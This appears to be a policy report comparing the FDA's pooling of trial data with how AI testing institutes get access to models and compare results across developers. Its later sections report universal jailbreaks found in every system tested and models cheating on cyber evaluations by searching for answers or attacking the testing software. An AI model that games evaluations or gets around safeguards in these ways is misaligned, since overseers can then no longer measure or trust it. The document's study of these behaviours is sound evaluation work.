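| FDA, 2007 | Patient records | 42 | Heart attack, chest pain and related problems | 1.4 (1.1 to 1.8) |
| FDA, 2010 | Patient records | 52 | Heart attack | 1.80 (1.03 to 3.25) |
| Wallach and colleagues, 2020 | Patient records | 33 | Heart attack | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) |

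So in 2007, the more detailed data hardly changed the overall answer. The FDA's outside advisers voted 20 to 3 that the drug increased the risk of these heart problems, and 22 to 1 to keep it on the market.

Patient records let the FDA examine who was at risk. About 600 patients were also taking nitrates, which treat chest pain and so are a sign of existing heart disease. Their odds ratio was 2.9, compared with 1.3 for everyone else. The group was small, and analysts who try enough subgroups will find some large differences by chance. Still, the difference was a clue doctors could use, and Nissen and Wolski could not have found it in trial totals.

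The last row of the table comes from a *BMJ* paper by Joshua Wallach and colleagues, who obtained patient records from GlaxoSmithKline years later. Where they could compare the records with the summaries earlier researchers had used, the records contained more heart attacks and fewer deaths from heart disease. Summaries can therefore get even basic counts wrong. The new ratio for heart attacks was lower than the earlier ones and compatible with no extra risk, but a broader outcome that included heart failure and death was still more common on rosiglitazone.

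All four intervals in the table overlap. The choice of trials and the definition of the outcome seem to have affected the ratio at least as much as the switch from summaries to patient records. More detailed data also couldn't make up for the shortage of heart attacks in trials that mostly lasted about six months and were designed to measure blood sugar.

The FDA restricted the drug in 2010 and lifted most of the restrictions from 2013. In lifting them, it relied on one long trial of 4,447 patients, RECORD. Critics had doubted the trial because patients and doctors knew who was taking which drug, so the FDA had GlaxoSmithKline pay for independent specialists to reassess each possible heart attack and death from the patients' records. They found no significant increase in either. This reassessment used more detail than a table of patient data contains, but from only one trial.

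The rosiglitazone case may understate the value of patient records, because its main question was about the average patient. In the FDA's 2006 antidepressant analysis, the average hid differences between age groups, and trial totals would have hidden them too. If every trial enrolled adults from 18 to 65, with an average age of about 42, the trials would be too similar in age for a comparison between them to show how results varied with age. The FDA could have asked every company for separate totals for each age group, but only if it had known beforehand which groups to ask about.

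### Formats: pooling before and after they became standard

For its 2004 analysis of antidepressants in children, the FDA asked manufacturers for patient data in a set layout, and experts at Columbia University classified the possible suicidal events by hand. Across the 24 trials, which had about 4,600 patients, about 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those on placebo. The FDA required a boxed warning 12 years before the CDISC formats became compulsory.

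So the FDA could pool trials without standing formats, if it was willing to design a new layout for each question and the companies were willing to fill it in. If a programmer needed two days to rearrange the files from one trial, the 372 trials in the adult analysis would take about three years of working time. The resulting files would be built for one question, so someone who later wanted to study weight gain in the same patients would have to ask the companies again.

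Heart tracings, or electrocardiograms (ECGs), were one of the first kinds of data for which the FDA set up something more permanent. They record the heart's electrical activity. The QT interval, one part of the tracing, shows how long the main pumping chambers take to contract and recover. Some drugs lengthen this interval, which can occasionally set off a fatal heart rhythm. The rhythm is so rare that trials of a new drug will usually miss it, so regulators look at the interval instead. In 2005 American, European and Japanese regulators agreed that companies should run a dedicated study for most new drugs, usually in healthy volunteers, to check whether the drug lengthens the interval by an average of only about 5 thousandths of a second.

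With an effect that small, a reviewer needs to know exactly how the company measured it. The FDA helped develop a digital format that stores the tracing with marks showing where each measurement starts and ends. Companies upload the files to a shared store, the ECG Warehouse, where reviewers can look at the tracings and check the marks with the same software for every drug. ECGs suit a standard format unusually well because they record a physical signal in the same units everywhere, so nobody has to decide whether "felt sick" at one hospital means the same as "queasy" at another.

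Most of these studies also give some volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that lengthens the QT interval by a small and well-known amount. If a study fails to detect moxifloxacin's effect, it could also have missed the new drug's. Because so many companies used the same comparison drug, FDA scientists led by Jeffry Florian could pool the moxifloxacin results from 20 studies. In *Population Pharmacokinetic and Concentration-QTc Models for Moxifloxacin* (2011), they estimated that the interval lengthened by about 3 thousandths of a second for each microgram of the antibiotic per millilitre of blood. Reviewers can now compare a new study with that benchmark. Besides sharing a file format, the companies had to include the same comparison drug and measure it in the volunteers' blood to make this pooling possible.

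Cancer is the other field in which the FDA has made pooling fairly routine. Three of its analyses show the scale:

| Analysis | Trials | Patients | Question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patricia Cortazar and colleagues, 2014 | 12 | 11,955 | If treatment before surgery removes all sign of a breast tumour, does the patient live longer? |
| Gideon Blumenthal and colleagues, 2015 | 14 | 12,567 | If a lung cancer drug shrinks tumours, do patients live longer? |
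| Jennifer Gao and colleagues, 2020 | 7 | 4,200 | Do three similar breast cancer drugs help every kind of patient? |

In the first two analyses, patients whose tumours shrank or disappeared lived longer than other patients in the same trials. But across trials, drugs with a larger effect on tumours did not reliably have a larger effect on survival. In the lung cancer analysis, differences in tumour shrinkage accounted for only about 9% of the variation between trials in the effect on survival.

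One likely reason is that patients whose tumours shrink may be healthier to begin with. Another is that many patients in the comparison groups switched to the new drug once their cancer got worse, which would hide any survival advantage. The researchers needed patient records to see the first pattern and many trials to see the second. A company with one successful trial could easily have taken the first as proof that its drug prolonged life.

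The third analysis most resembles the pooling that a government might want for AI models. The three drugs, made by competitors Pfizer, Novartis and Eli Lilly, block the same proteins, CDK4 and CDK6. Individual trials had too few patients with certain features, such as cancer that had spread only to the bones, to show much about how the drugs affected those patients. The pooled trials showed a consistent delay in the cancer's progress across all the groups the FDA examined. None of the three companies could have done this analysis with only its own trials.

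All seven trials in the third analysis, and every trial in the other two, began before the December 2016 deadline, so the compulsory formats can't be credited with these results. Many companies were already using CDISC formats by choice, which may well have saved the FDA a lot of work. Published accounts of pooled analyses rarely give the hours spent preparing the data, so the size of the saving is a matter of judgment.

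### What mattered most for drugs

Of the three, compulsion did the most to make pooling possible. Without it, researchers had a biased selection of antidepressant trials and no reliable way to detect the bias. Rival manufacturers sent the FDA their records in 2004 and 2006, when no law prescribed the layout. Compulsion explains this too, because they would need the agency's approval for their next drug.

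There is at least one important exception. The trials in the 2014 breast cancer analysis came mostly from academic research groups, which voluntarily shared their patient records with the FDA. These groups had a scientific interest in the answer and less to lose than a company whose product might turn out to be dangerous. Voluntary sharing can work under those conditions, although it gives no assurance about trials that nobody offered.

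Patient records let the FDA learn more from pooled trials, and they were indispensable for some questions. Without them, the FDA would probably have missed the danger of antidepressants to young adults. But for rosiglitazone's average effect, analyzing summaries in 2007 led to nearly the same answer as analyzing patient records.

Standard formats mainly reduced the work of pooling trial data. The FDA had already done its most consequential analyses of antidepressants without them, though this took a great deal of work by hand. But the amount of work required affects which questions people investigate. The FDA undertook those analyses because it already suspected a serious harm. When the files are ready to combine, an analyst can justify looking into a weaker suspicion or checking a class of drugs that nobody has complained about.

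## Getting access: what AI testing institutes are given

Federal regulations list what a company must put in a drug application, so anyone can look it up. UK AISI and CAISI have no such list of what developers must give them, so each developer decides what to share and negotiates the terms with them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that outside assessors usually see non-public information under one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether the assessors publish it.

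### The American agreements

In 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, made agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They did not include other leading developers or provide for publishing the results.

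CAISI announced three more agreements in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five developers. It said it had also renegotiated the earlier agreements. Under the agreements, CAISI can test models before release, assess them again afterwards and do research with the developers. The developers frequently supply models with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified facilities.

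By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. In this respect it can see more than FDA, which may never get the full patient tables for a drug that a company abandons.

The total of 40 is hard to interpret because CAISI did not say how many models or developers the evaluations covered, or how many models it had no chance to test. Nor did it say whether it has permission to combine one developer's results with another's, which pooling requires. The centre has since stopped publishing its research and has no permanent head, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, and the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office.

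### Executive order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 created a second route, which runs mainly through the security agencies. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with several steps:

1. The government develops classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks, and sets a threshold.
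2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on reaches the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

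The order lets developers decline and does not authorize compulsory licensing. It allows for conditions on confidentiality, intellectual property and how the government uses its access. Depending on their wording, these conditions could prevent an analyst from comparing rival developers' models.

The order's maximum of 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, which is close to the minimum of 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes as appropriate for most evaluations. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does, so the government could receive a model more than 30 days before its public release.

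The main weakness of this route for pooling results across companies is that it covers only cyber abilities. A government that wanted to know whether several models could help someone make a biological weapon would have to rely on CAISI's agreements instead. The threshold is also secret, so if the government has tested covered models from three developers and none from a fourth, an outsider cannot tell whether the fourth developer's models fell below the threshold or the developer chose not to take part.

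The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside is there to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, check the assessments.

Agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. In early August, a White House official said they had met the deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government had still not published the framework by September 10, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

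The Congressional Research Service warns that the framework could leave gaps if major developers decline to join, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short. It also says participants may face more probing questions about their models' design, training data, and the results of attempts to make the models misbehave. Good answers would help the government a great deal, but the prospect of these questions gives cautious developers a reason not to join.

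### The British institute

UK AISI also tests models on a voluntary basis, usually before release. It has a much larger budget than CAISI, but most of the developers whose models it needs are American. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September 2026 that "trusted relationships" let it test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Testing a range of models helps the institute follow progress at the frontier, but to count how many models share a fault, it would also need to know which ones it had not received.

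### Model, information and time

"Access" can mean several things, and a developer may give more of one than another. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model itself, information about the model, and time. They divide the information into four kinds: training data, how the developer sets the model up for users, internal evaluations, and safeguards.

They then define three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each includes everything in the one before:

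| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model | Query the model, read its chain of thought, use helpful-only versions, switch off safety filters | Train it further on the tester's own data, see the probabilities of its words and the filters' responses | See and alter its internal signals, inspect the filters directly |
| Training data | Which sensitive topics the developer included or left out | Same as AL1 | Detailed breakdown of the data and how the developer selected it |
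| Set-up for users | Standing instructions and tools | Settings and connections to other software | Full design of the software around the model |
| Internal evaluations | Statements about the results, such as whether any conflict with the tester's | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
| Safeguards | List, design and performance figures | Same as AL1 | Exact thresholds and the data used to train refusals |
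| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

AL1 also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. A tester could use them to see when an ability appeared.

Charnock and colleagues roughly match the levels to the types of testing they think different releases need. AL1 may be enough for a small update or a model that poses little risk, and AL2 suits a model significantly more capable than earlier ones. They would keep AL3 for the largest jumps in ability, releases that depend on the test results, or cases where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets.

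They also match the levels to the European code, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term exactly. They read the code as requiring developers who have signed it to provide at least AL1, but acknowledge that others could read it differently.

Training data is the only row in which AL2 adds nothing substantial for an analyst comparing developers. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any leading developer had told outside evaluators more about its training data than AL1 requires. Suppose two developers both say they removed papers on dangerous viruses from their training data. If a tester with AL1 or AL2 access finds that both models answer questions about these viruses well, the tester may not be able to learn how many such papers each developer's filters missed.

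Developers have reasons to limit access. An evaluator who can see word probabilities may be able to infer a model's size and parts of its design. A dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and a leaked list of weaknesses in the safeguards would help anyone get around them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time just before a release, when the developer has little to spare.

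Developers can manage some of these risks. A developer can let evaluators work with a model's internal values at its offices, or through an online connection that keeps the weights on its own servers. It can also give them temporary accounts and record what they do. Charnock and colleagues conclude that leading developers can already provide AL2. They are less sure about AL3, partly because the tools for protecting secrets are still cumbersome.

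### Where real engagements fall

Critics often complain that outside testers get a few days with a model and can do little more than an ordinary customer could. The complaint about time was fair for some important releases. In 2025 Anthropic gave outside evaluators a week with Claude Sonnet 4. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week, which is at most about a quarter of the 20 business days in AL1.

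In other engagements, testers had much more access than a customer would. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' design, the scores the filters assigned and weaknesses the developers already knew about. OpenAI says UK AISI used helpful-only models to test the safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that does tasks on a computer. UK AISI could also read the reasoning of the safety monitor, a separate model that checks for dangerous requests and responses. A tester who can see why the monitor let one request through can look for others that would exploit the same mistake.

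The deepest access any developer has announced went to private organizations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. Depending on the evaluation, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data, internal evaluation data and access to the staff responsible. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR will study OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and has also conducted a review covering four companies.

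On the Charnock scale these arrangements look roughly like this:

| Arrangement | What testers get | Nearest level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week | Below AL1 on time |
| CAISI's agreements | Often, models with safeguards reduced or removed | AL1 for the model |
| GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent: UK AISI | Helpful-only models, the monitor's reasoning | AL1 for the model, about AL2 for the safeguards |
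| OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety filters: UK AISI and CAISI | Several versions, design details, scores, known weaknesses | AL2 for the safeguards |
| Executive order 14409 | Up to 30 days | At most about AL1 on time |
| OpenAI's four private evaluators | Checkpoints, source code, some training and evaluation data | Parts of AL3 for information |

The placements are approximate because developers announce some of the access they give and seldom list what they withhold. Charnock and colleagues also worked from public information, and they warn that actual access may differ from what they describe. Some of their findings now look dated. When they wrote, no leading developer appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days, and no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private). OpenAI says its new evaluators will work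 over longer periods, some of them inside the company.

The newer arrangements give more access, but they make it more uneven. A tester may get one developer's model without safeguards for a month and another's only in its public form for four days. An analyst who pools the results needs to know this, since short or shallow access can make a model look less capable than it is. The arrangement with the four private evaluators does little to fix this for governments, because it covers only one developer and gives no government institute the same access. OpenAI has promised public reports, but these are summaries and may leave out the records needed to compare its models with another company's.

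A testing institute can ask for whatever is missing, as FDA's reviewers do, but a developer who says no has broken no rule.

### What voluntary sharing does to coverage

Suppose developers have 20 unreleased models between them, and 6 (30%) share a fault, such as a safeguard that fails against one particular trick. The developers offer a testing institute all 14 sound models but only 3 of the 6 faulty ones. The institute tests all 17 without error, finds the fault in 3 and concludes that the rate is 18%.

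Other patterns of sharing would give different answers:

| Faulty models shared | Sound models shared | Models in the pool | Share with the fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 20 | 30% |
| 3 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 17 | 18% |
| 1 of 6 | 14 of 14 | 15 | 7% |
| 3 of 6 | 7 of 14 | 10 | 30% |

In the last row, the institute sees only half the models and still gets the right rate, because the developers were equally likely to share either kind. (With so few models, luck would often push the figure up or down.) In the second row, it sees 17 models, or 85% of them, and gets the wrong rate, which more runs on each model would not correct.

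The size of the error depends on how common the fault is and how much less often developers share faulty models. If a proportion *p* of all models has the fault, and developers share faulty models *r* times as often as sound ones, the proportion of faulty models in the pool is *rp* ÷ (*rp* + 1 − *p*). Here *p* is 0.3 and *r* is 0.5, which gives 0.15 ÷ 0.85, or 18%.

Nobody has measured *r* for AI models. In the older antidepressant trials that Turner and colleagues examined, journals published 97% of the positive trials and 39% of the others, which makes *r* about 0.4. But a drug company knew how a trial had turned out before anyone decided whether to publish it, while an AI developer offers a model before the institute has tested it and has only its own internal evaluations to go on. A fault that the developer has not noticed cannot directly influence its decision to offer the model, so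 the bias should be weaker for faults that would surprise the developer. Outside tests are also most valuable for finding these faults.

Selection can happen without anyone trying to hide a fault. A developer in a hurry might cut its own safety work and also leave no time for outside testing, so the models missing from the pool would tend to be the worse ones. A developer might also limit who can use its most capable model because it is dangerous in the wrong hands.

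If the institute knows how many models exist, it can work out how large the error could be. When 3 of 17 models have faults and 3 more models are missing, the true rate is between 15%, if all the missing models are sound, and 30%, if all are faulty. An institute that doesn't know about the missing models can't calculate this range, so even a list of unreleased models would be useful. FDA gets something similar, because each application includes a full account of the company's studies.

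### Washington and the British institute

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had reviewed them, Politico reported on September 24. The White House wanted time to secure American computer systems before partners received the models, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

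By then, UK AISI had missed one model. De Zoete acknowledged in a letter to the parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said was available only to certain US organizations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. A senior US official told Politico that reviewing models first had been "our policy with every new frontier model". If so, the US may have finished reviewing Astra early enough to leave the institute time to test it, though Mint described the request as a change for the institute.

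The British government played down the effect and said that UK AISI was still working closely with the US government and both companies. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to a Reuters account of the report in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

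The two reports were 17 days apart, but the request may have been in force for longer. Even a 17-day delay could use up most of a 20-day testing period. The reversal also leaves the decision to the developers, who may still choose not to share.

UK AISI could not have checked whether the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models shared some hacking ability, because it had only one of the two. The reason it lacked the other was connected with that question, since the US government was worried about what such models could do to computer systems. Drug regulators seldom have this problem. If a company wants to sell its drug in the United States, another government cannot keep the trial data from FDA simply by asking the company to wait.

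### How much of the field remains open to testing

Voluntary access has nonetheless brought in most of the developers that matter to the US government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI all have agreements with CAISI, and these include the American companies with the best-known closed models. Meta was notably missing from the 2024 and 2026 announcements. Companies with agreements have reasons to keep them. They may need the government's goodwill, and refusing publicly would be embarrassing after a year of accidents with AI agents. Even a promise without legal force can have some effect. OpenAI said that its deals with the four private evaluators would help it meet commitments it had made in a voluntary White House accord.

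The invented example may therefore exaggerate the problem for CAISI, at least if it receives every major model from all five. But an agreement with a developer does not guarantee access to every version. UK AISI did not get Claude Mythos 5.1, despite its relationship with Anthropic. Missing versions are harder to notice than missing companies, because an outsider can name the leading developers but may not know what they are testing internally.

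Developers' consent matters less once a model is on sale, because an institute can open an account like anyone else and test the model. Safeguards may still keep the institute from seeing what the model can do, and usage limits may prevent enough runs for a reliable result. The institute would also learn of a fault shared by several companies' models only after the public had them.

An institute needs no agreement to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It can run these models on its own computers for as long as it likes, train them further and examine their internal signals. Its access to the model itself can match AL3, and no developer or foreign government can easily take that access away. It could test every major open-weight model for the same fault, and developers could not choose which of their published models it tested.

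This gives the institutes the fullest access to models they could study without the five developers' agreements. The five companies keep the weights of their leading models private, and a fault common in open-weight models may be more or less common in closed ones. Published weights also do not come with the training data, so an institute could find the same fault in eight open-weight models without knowing whether their developers had trained them on the same data.

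## Making results comparable and combining them: one set of tests for every developer

The FDA receives data from trials that companies designed themselves, so it needs common formats such as the CDISC standards to compare the results. A testing institute generates its own data, so once it has access to several developers' models, it can give them all the same tasks, tools and limits, and mark every answer by the same rules.

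If an institute writes a better test next year, it can also run that test on this year's models, as long as it still has access to them. The FDA cannot go back and collect weekly data from a 2016 trial that had monthly visits.

The drawback is that the institute has to build the tests, and models improve so fast that tests soon become too easy. Each time the institute replaces its tasks, it can no longer compare new results with older ones unless it keeps some of the old tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 comparison by AISI, used only 70 of the institute's 96 short cyber tasks to keep new models comparable with earlier ones.

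### What tests of more than 30 models showed

The broadest published result of this approach is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests of more than 30 leading models. It came out on December 18, 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In most of the tests, each model tried each task 10 times.

AISI's most informative finding about the whole industry is that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak gets a model to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of request. A developer testing only its own models could have learned that its own safeguards failed, but not that those of the other tested systems did too.

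Some safeguards were weaker than others. AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to find a jailbreak that got one model to produce answers about biological weapons or similar misuse, and more than seven hours to find one for a model released six months later. AISI also found large differences between recent models from different developers, which it attributed mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak, which nobody could have established from one company's models. In data from a public competition, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

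The report's other main findings concern what models can do:

| Ability | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber tasks for someone with one to three years' experience | Under 9% solved in late 2023 | 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% |
| Simplified tasks a model would need to copy itself to other computers | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% for two models |
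| Solving problems with laboratory experiments | First model beat human experts in mid-2024 | Every leading model tested did so |

Most of AISI's charts track the best model at each date, so the line rises only when a new model beats all the earlier ones. A government can see from such a line how capable the leading model is, but not whether its developer is far ahead of the others or level with them. The laboratory finding is more useful for combining results across developers because it covers every leading model AISI tested.

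AISI did not name the models or companies, and said it wanted to illustrate trends, not to compare developers. It also withheld details of its most sensitive tests. Anonymity probably makes developers more willing to take part, since a poor result won't be publicly linked to them. But it also prevents outside readers from grouping the results by developer or checking how many of the 30 models each developer made, both of which AISI could do from its records.

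AISI says its tests may understate what models can do, partly because it often could not train them further. For some models from before 2025, it tested a later checkpoint but plotted the result at the original release date. An ability added by an update would appear on the chart too early, so AISI may have underestimated the pace of improvement.

### Cyber tests in 2026

AISI did name the models in its 2026 cyber results. One of its measures is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a time horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

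In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. At the slower rate, the tasks that models can complete become nearly three times as long each year, and at the faster rate, nearly six times. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends.

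AISI tested how much the February estimate depended on any single model by leaving each one out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. For a question about the whole industry, it would be more useful to leave out all of one developer's models at a time, because a company's successive models tend to improve together.

To keep the results comparable, AISI limited every model to 2.5 million tokens per task. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.) Without the limit, the newest models solved so many tasks that AISI could not calculate a time horizon. But AISI also found that recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so this one probably makes the gap between old and new models look smaller than it is.

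Even with the limit, the test was nearly too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same with five. AISI could tell both models were very capable, but had too few hard tasks to measure where either would start to fail.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are practice networks that a model tries to break into by itself. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

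AISI judged GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview to be at a similar level, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. AISI concluded that cyber ability increasingly results from general progress in areas such as programming, without the need for specific training. If it had tested only Mythos Preview, it could not have ruled out that the ability came from something peculiar to Anthropic's training. The similar result from a second developer's model makes that explanation less likely, though two models are not much evidence for a general claim about AI development.

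The institute's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger defences and no route deliberately left open by its builders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported that those two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had tested only OpenAI's models and expected to test other developers' later. Until it does, the British government cannot learn from this result whether other developers' models have the same ability.

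A mistake in setting up the router in AISI's cyber range gave OpenAI's models an easier start than AISI had intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If AISI corrects the mistake before it tests an Anthropic or Google model, that model will face a harder task than OpenAI's did. To keep the results comparable, AISI would have to leave the mistake in place or retest the OpenAI models.

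### Open and closed models on the same tasks

In its July 2026 comparison, AISI used its common tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Each model had five attempts at each of the 70 tasks, with the usual token limit. For each open-weight model, AISI then found the closed model with the most similar score and measured the time between their release dates.

| Open-weight model | On 70 short tasks | On The Last Ones |
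| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

AISI estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A government can use this lag to roughly estimate how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with an ability that closed models already have. AISI trusted the short tasks more than the ranges because it had many more short tasks. It also repeated the comparison with all 96 tasks and a budget 20 times as large, and each open model still matched the same closed ones.

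The lag is measured against the best closed models, so it may grow again. When AISI tested GLM-5.2, the open models had not yet matched the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested another open-weight model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in 10 attempts.

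The institutes combined results from several sets of tasks with a method based on item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates how difficult each task is and how capable each model is. On the institutes' scale, an extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by 10. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or about a 91% chance.

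This helps when models have not all taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap. Because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and they based its overall score on a single set of 41 tasks. The tasks involved turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The institutes gave Kimi K3 a wider confidence interval than the other models because it was tested on fewer tasks. The interval may still be too narrow if Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at this kind of attack.

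### Using the same records to answer a new question

An institute that runs its own tests keeps a record of every attempt, so it has record-level data on the models it has tested. It can go back to those records much as the FDA went back to its antidepressant trials. For its Trends Report, AISI searched more than 2,700 records of earlier tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found no written reasoning in which a model stated an intention to do so.

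In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported a similar search of its cyber tests. AISI counted an attempt as cheating if the model broke the rules or went outside the scope of the task to get the answer, for example by searching the internet for a solution or attacking the testing software. Another AI model read through every attempt and applied this definition. The Decoder gives the rates:

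| Model | Developer | Share of attempts with cheating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

All five models cheated some of the time, and the more capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI concluded that how a developer trains a model strongly influences cheating. The true rates may be higher, because the model that checked the records will have missed some cases.

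Although AISI could give every model the same test, it could not make every developer provide the same kind of record, and this limited part of the analysis. AISI wanted to know whether models think about cheating before they do it, but it left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 often wrote no reasoning for the relevant step.

### Why developers' published results do not add up

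Developers also test their own models and publish many of the results when they release the models. Adding these to an institute's results would give it more data, but the results may not be comparable, because two published percentages can differ for reasons unrelated to the models.

| What may differ | Example | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks | GLM-5.2 on AISI's short tasks and on its ranges | A lag of 4 months or nearly 7 |
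| Model version | Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview | Stronger cyber results from the newer one, including the first completion of Cooling Tower |
| Software around the model | AISI's improved set-up and its previous best, with the same model | A gain of nearly 10 percentage points on cyber tasks |

The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a model solves each task in 30% of attempts. One developer might report 30%, while another might allow five attempts per task, count the task as solved if any of them works, and report 83% for the same ability. Kimi K3 and a model that succeeds in 7 of 10 attempts have both "solved" The Last Ones, so a reader can't tell from that word how often a model succeeds.

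A model's score also depends on how the tester counts cheating. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts, of which it completes 3 honestly, cheats on 4 and fails 3. It scores 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 50% (3 out of 6) if the tester throws out the attempts that involved cheating.

This happened on a much larger scale when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR gives each model more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and calculates the length of task the model can complete half the time. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up.

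| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon |
| --- | --- |
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Left out | About 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| As success | Over 270 hours |

R&D World reports that METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating also discarded some of the most informative tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. With so few long tasks left, the interval extended to more than five years of full-time work.

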